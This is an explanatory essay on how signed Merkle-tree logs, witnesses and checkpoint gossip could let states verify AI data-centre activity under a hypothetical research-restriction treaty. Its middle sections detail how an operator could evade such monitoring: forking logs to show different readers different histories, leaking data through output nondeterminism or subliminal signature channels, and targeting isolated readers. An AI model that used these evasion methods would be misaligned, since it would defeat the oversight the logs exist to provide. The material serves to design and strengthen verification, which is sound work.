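# Custody and witnessing of AI activity logs under international agreements

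## How a signed log of AI activity works

An AI activity log is a running record of what the AI systems in a data centre do: the models they train, the requests they answer, and the programs that AI agents run there. Governments that agreed to restrict AI research could require data centres to keep and sign such logs, so that later changes would be detectable. But the company that runs the data centre would still write the log, and if it held every copy, it could rewrite the record and sign the new version. Such a rewrite would be detectable only if someone else held a piece of the log. This piece can be as small as a checkpoint, a signed summary of the whole log at one moment. (Machine-learning researchers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a model's weights.) Custody concerns who holds the checkpoints and the signing keys. In witnessing, an independent party, the witness, also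 checks that each new checkpoint extends the last one it saw, and then countersigns it.

As of December 2026, AI companies and several governments have made voluntary commitments on AI safety, but no treaty requires a data centre to keep a signed log or to give anyone its checkpoints.

In an imagined case, a laboratory in State A runs a large data centre and issues a checkpoint every hour under an agreement that restricts AI research. The laboratory is the operator, meaning the body that runs the data centre and writes the log, and State A is the host state. State B, a rival that trusts neither of them, is the monitoring state. Several other states also take part, as does an international agency that the parties set up to run verification. State B wants to be sure that the log it inspects in June is the log the laboratory wrote in March, while State A wants State B to learn as little else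 as possible.

### Hashes, signatures and the tree

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The laboratory can therefore give State B the hash of a document today and keep the document itself. If the laboratory hands over the document next year, State B can hash it and confirm that it has not changed by checking that the two hashes match.

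A digital signature ties a string of data to a signer. The laboratory computes the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. As long as the signature algorithm is secure, only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check.

The laboratory could simply hash its whole log as one file and sign the hash. State B would then need the whole log to check anything at all, which is exactly what State A does not want. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes built up from the entries, gets round this. Suppose the log holds eight entries:

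```
                      root
                /              \
           1-4                    5-8
         /     \                /     \
      1-2       3-4          5-6       7-8
      / \       / \          / \       / \
     1   2     3   4        5   6     7   8
```

For a log of eight entries, the laboratory hashes each entry, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing to get two, and then one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry and on their order. If someone alters entry 3, then hash 3, hash 3-4, hash 1-4 and the root all change.

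The standard form of this structure comes from the web, where public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out the rules for such logs. It is an experimental specification of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The signed summary contains the time, the number of entries and the root, which together take 48 bytes with SHA-256, plus any extensions. To guard against forgery, the log adds a byte with value 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off the two hashes beneath 3-4 as a logged entry.

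Suppose State B holds the checkpoint for eight entries and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The laboratory sends entry 3 and an inclusion proof made up of hashes 4, 1-2 and 5-8. State B hashes entry 3 and joins the result with hash 4 to get 3-4. It then joins 1-2 with 3-4 to get 1-4, and 1-4 with 5-8 to get a root. If this root equals the one in the signed checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log, in third place. State B learns nothing about the other seven entries except the three hashes in the proof.

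A consistency proof lets State B check that the laboratory has not rewritten earlier entries between two checkpoints. Suppose the nine o'clock checkpoint covered four entries and the ten o'clock checkpoint covers eight. State B already has the nine o'clock root, hash 1-4, so the laboratory needs to send only hash 5-8. State B hashes the two together and compares the result with the ten o'clock root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and the laboratory has only added new ones.

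The proof is this short because four entries fill one complete branch of the tree. If the earlier checkpoint had covered six entries, the laboratory would have needed to send three hashes: 5-6, 7-8 and 1-4. State B would rebuild the old root from 1-4 and 5-6, and the new one from all three. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries never needs more than log₂ *n* (rounded up) plus one hashes.

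An inclusion proof grows just as slowly, because it needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and every extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Eight entries need three levels (2³ = 8), and a million need 20 (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With 32-byte hashes, a proof for a million entries therefore takes at most 640 bytes, whatever the entries contain. In the older design, a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the one before it, and the work of checking that one version extends another grows in proportion to the length of the log. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a log for the actions of AI agents, uses the Merkle tree for this reason, so the mathematics behind web certificate logs has already been applied to AI. The settings are less alike, because anyone may read a certificate log, while the laboratory's entries concern trade secrets and customers' data.

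Signing the root protects it against tampering on its way to the reader and commits the log's operator to it, "making misbehaviour undeniable", according to *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to the log software Trillian. The commitment matters more to State B, because it can show the agency a root signed by the laboratory, whereas it could have made up an unsigned one.

### Why an agreement on AI research would want such logs

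AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. If an agreement limits only chips, better algorithms will keep raising what the permitted chips can do. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that a durable halt to superintelligence development would also have to restrict some research, and asks how governments could verify each other's compliance. Scher leaves open which research to ban and treats the agreement as hypothetical.

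Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight mechanisms, including whistleblowers, interviews and international search warrants, help to find covert projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher notes that some of these, such as educating researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

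Scher covers logs under "recordkeeping and disclosure on request". A high-risk organisation would keep an auditable record of its important activities, such as code changes, computing workloads and meeting notes, and give inspectors selected parts when they ask. He mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of the organisation's software code as one way to do this. The closest precedent he gives is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare relevant activities and open facility records during inspections. He ranks recordkeeping tenth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. He writes that it is easier to accept than a resident auditor but offers weaker evidence.

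That seems right for an ordinary archive, which an organisation can alter once it knows what the inspectors are looking for. A log with checkpoints held by another state is harder to alter. It would also support mechanisms that Scher ranks much higher, such as AI-assisted code review, which he puts first in the same group. One difficulty he names with code review is that outside inspectors must verify that the right review happens every time it should. If each code change and each review left an entry in a log that State B could check, State B could spot a change without a review. The log fixes the material that the reviewers work on, so that the laboratory cannot swap it later, but it does not replace the reviews.

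Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. This makes logs of AI activity more useful than they would be today, and probably easier to accept, since monitoring software closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. It also makes evasion easier, because anyone can copy an AI system and run it in secret.

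### Hashing all traffic at the edge of the data centre

If the laboratory's own software writes the entries, State B has to trust that software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the record with network taps on every link between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves. The monitoring side receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the plaintext. An inspector can later pick a hash and demand the data that produced it.

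The tap is part of a Secure Gateway Device. Internet traffic usually reaches a data centre encrypted, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. In the main version of the design, the Secure Gateway Device sits just behind that gateway, where the traffic is in plaintext, and handles each packet in two stages.

The device first writes random values over the packet header fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, such as port numbers. Otherwise, an operator could use these fields to smuggle out the results of secret work a few bits at a time. If either side chose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so each side's equipment commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device uses a combination of the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too.

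In the second stage, a processor takes the contents of a group of packets, without the headers, and computes one hash for the group. Neither State A nor State B will trust a chip supplied by the other, so Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light in two. With these, each side relies only on its own chips and the physics of the splitters. A splitter gives the operator its own copy of the hash processor's output, so the operator can check that it contains the correct hashes and nothing else. The monitoring side uses its own splitters to check that the operator has not tampered with the hashes.

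Putting more packets into each hash reduces storage but makes each check larger. With one hash per packet, the monitoring side has to store a great many hashes but can ask for very small pieces of data. With one hash for a month of traffic, it stores almost nothing, but checking that hash means recomputing a month of work. Confidentiality also requires a minimum amount of data per hash, because although nobody can run a hash function backwards, anyone can guess an input and see whether the hash matches. If only one token (the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step) in a hashed message is unpredictable, there are only some 200,000 possibilities, and State B could try them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, and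 add that hashing 100 packets together removes the problem. Any log whose entries are hashes is open to the same attack if a reader can guess what an entry contains.

The volume of data would be large, but storing it would be affordable. If a cluster of 100,000 chips sent out 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet, the device would compute 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year, one for each packet. The hashes would take up 200 petabytes and the plaintext another 1,260. Hard drives for the plaintext would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate assumes extremely wasteful data handling, and the real figures could be several orders of magnitude lower.

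Inspectors need to check only a very small fraction of the logged records. When the monitoring side challenges a hash, the operator sends the plaintext to a separate secure facility, which checks it against the hash and reruns the computation without showing the content to the monitoring side. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one false record, however many records the log contains.

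Nobody has built the device yet. Most of its components are already in use elsewhere (stock exchanges use comparable taps to watch their traders), and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration in a few months. They also write that the design still needs testing, including attempts by specialists in digital and physical security to break it.

### What one entry could contain

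An inspector who wants to know what an AI agent was doing on a given afternoon would prefer a structured record to raw hashed packets. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), submitted to the IETF in February, proposes a format for such records. Birkholz and colleagues issued a revised version at the end of August. It is still a working draft, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

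A record in this format identifies the model, its provider and the session, then lists events in order. Each entry is a message, a tool call, the result of a tool call, a piece of the model's reasoning, or a system event such as a change of permissions. The entry for a tool call gives the tool's name and the exact input. If an agent at the laboratory launched a training run, the record would contain the command, its output and, where the provider exposes it, the reasoning behind the command. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor needs their cooperation to read it.

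Such records are full of passwords, file contents, customers' questions and other things that no laboratory would send abroad. In the running example, each log entry would therefore be the hash of a record, and the record itself would stay in the data centre until an inspector has grounds to ask for it. Birkholz and colleagues suggest a similar approach for privacy reasons, in which organisations keep cryptographic commitments after deleting the personal data. For arms control, organisations would have to delay the deletion, because a hash whose record is gone proves only that some record once existed.

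The draft responds to domestic rules, which are the nearest thing to a binding duty to log AI activity. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and the records to be kept for at least six months. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Operators owe these duties to their own regulators, who can send in the police if the records look wrong, whereas State B has no police in State A.

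### Activity that never reaches the log

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it cannot show that every event was logged. *Right to History* requires its log to number events consecutively, so if an operator later removed event 5, the gap would be visible. The numbering does not reveal events that never received a number.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a valid signature establishes who produced a record, but not whether the record is true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. They add that a signer can still deny misbehaviour by claiming that somebody stole the key, or by disputing the date, unless independent evidence contradicts the claim.

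Taps on the wires hash whatever passes, which removes much of the operator's freedom to leave things out of the log. But a computation whose results never cross the wires produces no traffic to hash. The device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues makes it harder to get results out of the cluster, but they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent covert work inside. An operator can also hide data in the models' outputs. Language models do not always give exactly the same answer to the same request, so an inspector who reruns a request has to tolerate small differences, and those differences can carry hidden data. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips at full load and the operator in control of every output, this channel would carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would shrink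 the channel, and engineers have made progress on that. The scheme also assumes that data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio or a signal on the power line, and only physical inspection can establish this.

A bigger gap is that the log covers only the data centres State A has declared, so even a perfect log would not warn State B of a secret one. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verifying research restrictions. They can be small. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at scale takes far more computing power, which would push a cheat towards larger, more visible clusters. To find the small ones, State B has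 to rely on whistleblowers and spies.

### Who keeps the hashes

The published proposals give little detail on custody. Scher says that organisations should maintain the record and submit parts of it on request, which leaves it with the operator. He does not say who else would hold a copy of the signed ledger. His verification authorities might be a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries, but he leaves its design to politicians. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that outside services register records and third parties witness the signing, but they do not say who should fill these roles.

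Cankaya and colleagues are the most definite about who stores what. The Verifier stores the hashes, and the Prover, their word for the operator, stores the plaintext for as long as the agreement requires. But their Verifier is a single party, which in the running example could be State B or the agency. If State B alone stores the hashes, the other states must rely on its account of what the laboratory committed to.

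Their paper describes a pool of hashes, without a Merkle tree over it. Adding one is an extrapolation from web logs, but it would make custody much easier. A tree over a full year of 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes would be 53 levels deep, so an inclusion proof would take less than two kilobytes. One party would have to store all 200 petabytes of hashes, because computing proofs requires the lower levels of the tree, but everyone else could store only the checkpoints. At one an hour, there would be 8,760 checkpoints a year, which would fit on a memory stick, so even the smallest state in the agreement could keep a full set.

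Holding checkpoints takes few resources, but the holders may not all have received the same ones. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat the audits in their specification by showing inconsistent views to different readers. Users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party, which State B cannot do with a laboratory in State A.

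## Forked logs that show different histories to different readers

A log has forked when its operator has used one key to sign two checkpoints that cannot belong to the same growing log. If both checkpoints cover the same number of entries, different roots prove a fork. If one covers more entries, the log has forked when no consistency proof can connect them. Cryptographers call it equivocation, or a split view, when the operator shows the two histories to different readers.

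State B can detect on its own that an old entry was rewritten, because no consistency proof will connect its last checkpoint to the next one. Strictly speaking, this is also a fork, but State B has seen checkpoints from both histories. Comparing checkpoints does not reveal that an entry was left out, because State B and the agency hold identical checkpoints of the same incomplete log.

Withholding a checkpoint leaves State B with a history that is out of date but true. State B can see that the ten o'clock checkpoint has not arrived, and can check it against the nine o'clock one when it does. The log forks only if the laboratory then signs a continuation for State B that differs from the one it gave the agency.

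### Two valid histories of the same hour

At nine o'clock the laboratory's log holds four entries, and State B and the agency receive the same checkpoint. During the next hour the laboratory carries out a large training run that the agreement forbids. Agency inspectors are in the building and can see that the chips are busy, so the agency's history has to include a large job. Entry 6 in that history describes the job as permitted medical research. State B has nobody in the building, but its experts would question medical research on that scale, so entry 6 in its history records routine customer requests instead.

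The laboratory builds two trees. An asterisk marks each hash that differs in State B's version:

```
   Agency's history              State B's history

        root                          root*
       /    \                        /     \
    1-4      5-8                  1-4       5-8*
            /   \                          /    \
         5-6     7-8                   5-6*      7-8
        /   \                          /   \
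       5     6                        5     6*
```

The laboratory signs both roots with the same key, and both checkpoints give the time as ten o'clock and the number of entries as eight. To show consistency with the nine o'clock checkpoint, the laboratory sends hash 5-8 to the agency and hash 5-8* to State B. Each reader combines this with hash 1-4, which it already has, and gets the root in its own checkpoint. If either reader asks for proof that entry 6 is in the log, the laboratory sends the same three hashes, 5, 7-8 and 1-4, and the reader's calculation again gives the root in its own checkpoint.

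Every signature and proof is valid, so neither reader can find the fork alone. To find it, someone who holds one history has to compare checkpoints with someone who holds the other. They would then see that the laboratory had signed two different roots for the same log at eight entries.

### Why the two histories can never merge again

The theory of forks comes from research on file storage. In *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) wanted to let people share files on a server they did not trust. Such a server can always hide one user's change from another, so they settled for a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. Under fork consistency, if the server hides even a single change, the two users will never again see each other's changes, and they will notice this as soon as they are in contact.

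Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, turned the idea into a working file system and explained it with a simplified version. In that version, the server keeps a list of everything users have read or written. Before each action, a user's software downloads the list, checks that the user's own last action is in it, adds the new action and signs the whole list. Suppose Ana changes a file and the server hides the change from Ben. When Ben next acts, he signs a list without Ana's change. If the server later shows Ana anything Ben has done since, his signed list comes with it, and her software rejects it because her change is missing. To avoid detection, the server must never again show either user the other's new actions.

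A laboratory that shows two readers different versions of entry 6 in a Merkle tree log must maintain both histories for as long as the agreement lasts. The hash of entry 6 feeds into every later root, so the two histories will never share a root again, even if all later entries are identical. Every hour, the laboratory has to sign a separate checkpoint for each history. It must also keep track of which reader has which history and answer every request from the right tree. If one of the agency's inspectors later takes a job with State B and brings a single checkpoint from after the fork, State B can check it against its own history and discover the fork.

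If each reader has checked every new checkpoint against the one before, any conflict with an old checkpoint is also a conflict with the newest. State B and the agency therefore need to compare only their latest checkpoints, and a comparison in June exposes a fork made in March.

In SUNDR, Ana and Ben both write to the shared history, so ordinary work keeps bringing them into contact. State B and the agency only read the log, so their two histories are compared only if they arrange it. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to strengthen fork consistency, and both would also work for AI logs. One is a trusted machine that updates a single file every five seconds and, like any user, signs the history it has seen. Anyone who sees its latest update knows that the server can have shown users different histories for five seconds at most. In an AI log, a witness that countersigns each checkpoint would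 serve the same purpose, preventing forks that comparing histories can only detect afterwards.

The other suggestion is that users contact each other directly. A server that cannot interrupt this contact cannot maintain a fork. If the server might be able to interrupt it, Li and colleagues say that cautious users can stop using the files until contact returns. State B could follow a similar rule and treat new checkpoints as unchecked while it cannot reach the other readers.

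### How Certificate Transparency left gossip unfinished

The largest test of these ideas has been on the web. Hundreds of certificate authorities can each issue a certificate for almost any site, so an attacker can impersonate a bank by compromising only the weakest authority. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) explains that Certificate Transparency arose because attackers had broken into some authorities and others had issued certificates without proper checks.

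Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. The log operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, and browsers reject certificates that come without such promises. A bank, for example, can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. But an attacker who controls a log can show a victim's browser a history that includes a false certificate and show the bank a history that omits it.

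The first standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), recommends that all readers of a log gossip, which means exchanging at least their checkpoints. This would expose conflicting views promptly. The standard leaves the method to "a separate document" and lists "We may describe some gossip protocols" among possible future changes.

Work on that document began in 2014. The 2018 version, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter), describes three ways for browsers to share the log data they collect. They can return signed promises to the websites that supplied them, which forward the promises to auditors. They can leave checkpoints on web servers for other visitors to pick up, or send everything to an auditor they trust. In slides for an IETF meeting in Singapore, also titled *Gossiping in CT*, Nordberg reported that he knew of no browser that had built any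 of this, although two auditors were using parts of it. The draft expired in July 2018 without becoming a standard. The 2021 revision of the main specification, by Laurie and colleagues, left remedies for split views out of scope.

Privacy was a large part of the difficulty with gossip. A browser that reports the certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user has visited. Sharing checkpoints is safer because everyone should have the same ones, but a log operator could give one user a unique checkpoint and recognise that user wherever the checkpoint turns up. Nordberg and colleagues therefore let browsers share only recent checkpoints, and none from logs that issue them too often. Gossip also needed new software in browsers and on websites at the same time.

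These obstacles would mostly disappear between states. The agreement would name the readers, and all of them should already hold the same checkpoint, so sharing it would reveal nothing new. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, short enough for a diplomat to read over the telephone. The failure of gossip on the web is therefore weak evidence that it would fail between governments, but it does show that readers may not start comparing checkpoints just because a standard recommends it.

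### Passing checkpoints through websites and routers

In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) proposed comparing checkpoints over the connections that browsers already make to websites. When a browser visits a participating site, it sends the newest checkpoint it holds, and the server replies with its own. Both sides check that the two are consistent and keep the one that covers more entries. The server sends that checkpoint to later visitors, so people who have never been in contact indirectly compare checkpoints.

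If the two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the browser has two contradictory signed statements that anyone can verify. If they cover different numbers, the browser has to request a consistency proof from the log. The operator of a forked log can only send an invalid proof or fail to reply. Chuat and colleagues point out that neither is solid evidence, so other participants have to repeat the request. State B and the agency can avoid this problem by keeping all their checkpoints and comparing two from the same hour.

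One simulation covered a year's web traffic in 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part and a new checkpoint every two hours. Most of the overhead came from fetching proofs. When browsers and servers exchanged only checkpoints, the extra requests to the log came to 8.58% of the participants' secure connections. When they sent the consistency proof along with the checkpoints, the extra requests fell to 0.0058%. About 70% of participating browsers then held a checkpoint from the last 24 hours at any time. Without these exchanges, known as gossip, the share was below 22% if browsers contacted the log only about certificates that were new to them. With gossip through google.com alone, the share was still 64%, which suggests that a single busy site can provide most of the benefit.

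These percentages measure how well recent checkpoints spread, and Chuat and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly show how well a protocol detects attacks. They argue that if a government intercepts all its citizens' connections and feeds them a false history, a single citizen who takes a laptop abroad and visits a participating site will probably expose the attack, provided enough browsers and sites take part.

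*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to detect forked logs without browsers having to do the work. Routers and switches copy every unencrypted checkpoint that passes through them and send the copies to a separate machine, which later asks the log for proof that they are all consistent with its current history. The machine hides the origin of its requests, for example by using the anonymity network Tor, so the log operator cannot tell which of two histories to show it.

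To estimate the effect, Dahlberg and colleagues traced the routes from about 3,500 networks to two log servers every day for 20 days. If 32 of the largest networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of the measured clients' routes to Google's server and 58.1% of their routes to the server of NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. The routes hardly changed over the 20 days, so an attacker who found an unprotected client could probably deceive it for at least that long. The design also fails if an attacker controls the client's whole connection, or if checkpoints travel encrypted, as more and more web traffic does.

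Hiding who sent a request would be of limited use under an agreement with ten named readers. Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes a similar method in which a reader requests the same checkpoint twice, once under its own name and once anonymously, and compares the answers. This works for a public log because strangers consult it all the time. A laboratory with a confidential log would probably refuse anonymous requests, and even if it had to answer them, it could guess which of the ten readers had sent them.

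### What browsers and log operators do now

Dahlberg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no gossip mechanism was in wide use, and browser makers have since relied mainly on central checks. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google's Chrome has a monitor that tests the logs for consistency in near real time, and its engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. The log operator chooses which history a central monitor receives, so the monitor also needs reports from elsewhere. Since version 90, Chrome has collected a sample of the signed promises seen by users with enhanced protection switched on. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced plans to extend this to everyone who had not opted out of Safe Browsing, Google's protection against dangerous sites. *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (DeBlasio, 2023) confirms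 that users who opt out take no part.

Apple comes closer to the original idea. Its messaging service keeps a log of users' encryption keys, and Fasllija reports that the app hides log hashes inside a small share of encrypted messages so users' devices can compare them. Some log operators are preparing for witnesses instead. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing witness, a staging witness, and a production witness still under construction.

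Certificate logs have forked several times, and the known causes are ordinary operational faults. In *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, Sleevi (2016) announced that Chrome would stop accepting a log run by Izenpe, which had used the same key for its real log and a test log. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) announced the same for a log run by Venafi, which had presented two histories after an outage at its cloud provider. Transparency.dev attributes the Venafi fork to a botched recovery, and reports that two more logs forked in 2020 because their operator had connected a test log to the live system's database. Fasllija cites Izenpe and Venafi as documented attacks, but Sleevi's notices describe both as accidents. A laboratory could also fork its log by accident if it restored the wrong backup, so State B should not assume that a fork is deliberate.

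### The odds that a comparison finds the fork

Suppose ten parties read the laboratory's log, and the laboratory has shown State B one history and the other nine another. The ten readers form 45 possible pairs, and State B belongs to nine of them. A pair drawn at random therefore has a 9 in 45 chance, or 20%, of exposing the fork. For *n* readers the chance is 2/*n*, and for *k* comparisons, each between a newly drawn pair, the chance of finding the fork at least once is

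1 − (1 − 2/*n*)ᵏ

If a laboratory shows one of ten readers a different log, ten comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of readers have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of exposing it. Reaching 99% takes 21 comparisons. The laboratory is least likely to be caught if it deceives as few readers as possible. If it split the ten into two groups of five, 25 of the 45 pairs would expose it, and ten comparisons would almost certainly include one of them.

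The formula assumes that any two readers are equally likely to compare checkpoints, and that each comparison is independent of the last. States do not behave like this. They talk mostly to their allies, and to the same allies each time. The table shows how much this matters:

| How the readers meet | Chance per comparison | Chance after ten | Comparisons needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs; State B alone has the other history | 20% | 89% | 14 |
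| Random pairs; five readers have each history | 56% | 99.97% | 4 |
| State B alone has the other history and takes part a tenth as often as in random pairing | 2% | 18% | 149 |
| Two blocs, each with its own history; one comparison in 100 crosses between them | 1% | 10% | 299 |
| Two blocs, each with its own history; no contact between them | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The laboratory can choose which reader to deceive, and it will know from news reports which states are on bad terms. The chance of detection should therefore be calculated for the reader with the fewest contacts. An ally of State A that receives both histories can also help hide the fork by giving State B a copy of State B's own checkpoint, so that the comparison appears to succeed. State B gains most from comparing checkpoints with a party that has no wish to protect State A.

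With only ten readers, the pairs can be fixed in advance instead of chosen at random. Suppose the readers form a ring and each compares checkpoints with the next. If everyone reports honestly, these ten comparisons are certain to expose any fork, because somewhere in the ring a reader with one history is next to a reader with the other. The ring still works if one pair of neighbours stops comparing checkpoints, because the other nine comparisons connect all ten readers. If two pairs stop, the ring splits into two groups, and the laboratory can show each group a different history undetected.

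How long a fork can go unnoticed depends on how often the readers compare checkpoints. If the two blocs exchange them only at a monthly meeting, the laboratory can hide a fork for up to a month, long enough to finish many experiments. An hourly exchange would cut this to an hour and cost almost nothing, but governments that distrust each other would have to keep a communication channel open even in a crisis.

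## What custody means: control of records, checkpoints and keys

State B and the agency can compare checkpoints only if each has kept its own copies. Keeping checkpoints is one of four powers that people often group together as custody, along with keeping the underlying records, holding the key that signs the checkpoints, and deciding which signed checkpoints count as valid. An agreement can give each power to a different party.

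Whoever keeps the records decides what anyone can later learn from the log. In arms control, the keeper is usually the state under inspection. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that a state commit at the outset to a complete declaration of its military sites, without handing over the data. The keeper can also release only part of a record. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, a device then under development to sign data from monitoring sensors. The host could review the data and black out parts without making the monitoring side doubt that the data were authentic.

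A party that holds checkpoints can show that a record was rewritten, but it cannot force anyone to produce the record. If State B holds all 8,760 checkpoints from a year and a fire destroys the laboratory's drives, State B can still prove how many entries the log had but can no longer find out what they contained.

Whoever controls the signing key decides what the log commits to, and the key can be kept far from the party that controls it. In a sensor protocol from Sandia National Laboratories (2019), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, each sensor signs its own data, and its enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering, so a monitoring state could leave the key in a rival's building for years.

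On the web, browser makers decide which checkpoints to accept. When Google stopped accepting Izenpe's log, Izenpe still had its records and key, but Chrome no longer accepted its signature. An agreement on AI could give this power to the agency or to a quorum of countersigning states.

### Seismometers on a rival's territory

Sandia faced the conflict over these powers in the early 1970s, when it was designing seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. According to Gustavus Simmons in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything the stations sent, or the United States could have used them to transmit things the treaty did not allow. The United States, as monitor, had to be sure that the host could not replace an incriminating reading with a harmless one. Simmons calls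 this authentication without secrecy, and believes the seismic stations were the first application to need it.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, used a secret key because public-key cryptography had not yet appeared in the open literature. Anyone who can check a message with a secret key can also forge one. The station reduced each stretch of readings to a short code that depended on all of them, encrypted the code with the secret key, and attached it to the readable data. Cryptographers now call the encrypted code a message authentication code.

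The host could read the seismic data at once, but it could not interpret the code until the monitor handed over the key, after the data had arrived. The host then recomputed the code and confirmed that it contained no hidden message. Both sides relied on the difficulty of finding a key that turns given data into a given code. The host would have had to do this to forge a reading, and the monitor would have had to do it to smuggle out a message in the code. Because each short block of data had a new key, the host waited for the key only slightly longer than a signal takes to travel both ways by satellite.

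Public-key cryptography removed the wait. The United States could put a private key in the borehole with the seismometer, in a package that erased the key if anyone tampered with it, and give the matching public key to the Soviet Union and anyone else. The station encrypted its readings together with its station number, the date, the time and a message count. The Soviet Union could decrypt each message before letting it leave the country, and the United States accepted a message only if it decrypted to the expected station number, date and count.

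The host's fear of hidden messages was reasonable. Simmons showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) that a signature can carry a secret message to a chosen reader while passing every check the host can make. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he traces the discovery to a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Desmedt responded in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* with signatures that provably cannot carry such messages. An AI log would need something similar if State B supplied the signing device. With 32 hidden bytes in each hourly signature, a year of checkpoints would carry about 280 kilobytes, which is far too little for a model but enough for many passwords.

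### From one key to a chain of devices

Neither version could settle a dispute. If the readings showed an explosion and the United States took them to the United Nations, the Soviet Union could say that the Americans had made them up. Nobody could prove otherwise, because the United States held the key. This was a serious problem if the monitoring country had to convince anyone else, but not if it only wanted to decide on its own response. Simmons gives the example of 1962, when the United States resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium the year before.

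Sandia considered mixing secret numbers from the host, the monitor and an arbiter into one key that none of them would know. Simmons found no flaw in the logic, but the parties would have had to trust the equipment. (A modern threshold signature never assembles the key in one place, though each shareholder still has to trust its own machine.) Sandia therefore chained separate devices together. Each party builds its own device and gives it a private key that nobody else knows. The devices encrypt the data one after another, and everyone holds all the public keys needed to remove the layers. The parties can use different algorithms.

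With three parties, a forger needs three private keys. The host cannot disown a damaging message by publishing its own key and claiming that anyone could have written it, because the other two layers remain valid. The host and the arbiter cannot fool the monitor by conspiring, because the monitor's own layer will be missing or wrong. In the worst case, where all the others conspire against the monitor, it will still know which messages are genuine but will be unable to prove this to outsiders.

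*A New Family of Authentication Protocols* (Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues) describes a related system from the 1970s for sensors in missile silos under the SALT II arms treaty. A Soviet device encrypted each message and an American one encrypted it again. The parties released their keys only after everyone, including third parties such as the United Nations, had logged the message. Once the keys were released, anyone could have forged an old message, but the forgery would not have matched the logged copies. Those copies served the purpose of a public-key signature, which makes the system a clear early precedent for giving checkpoints to several parties.

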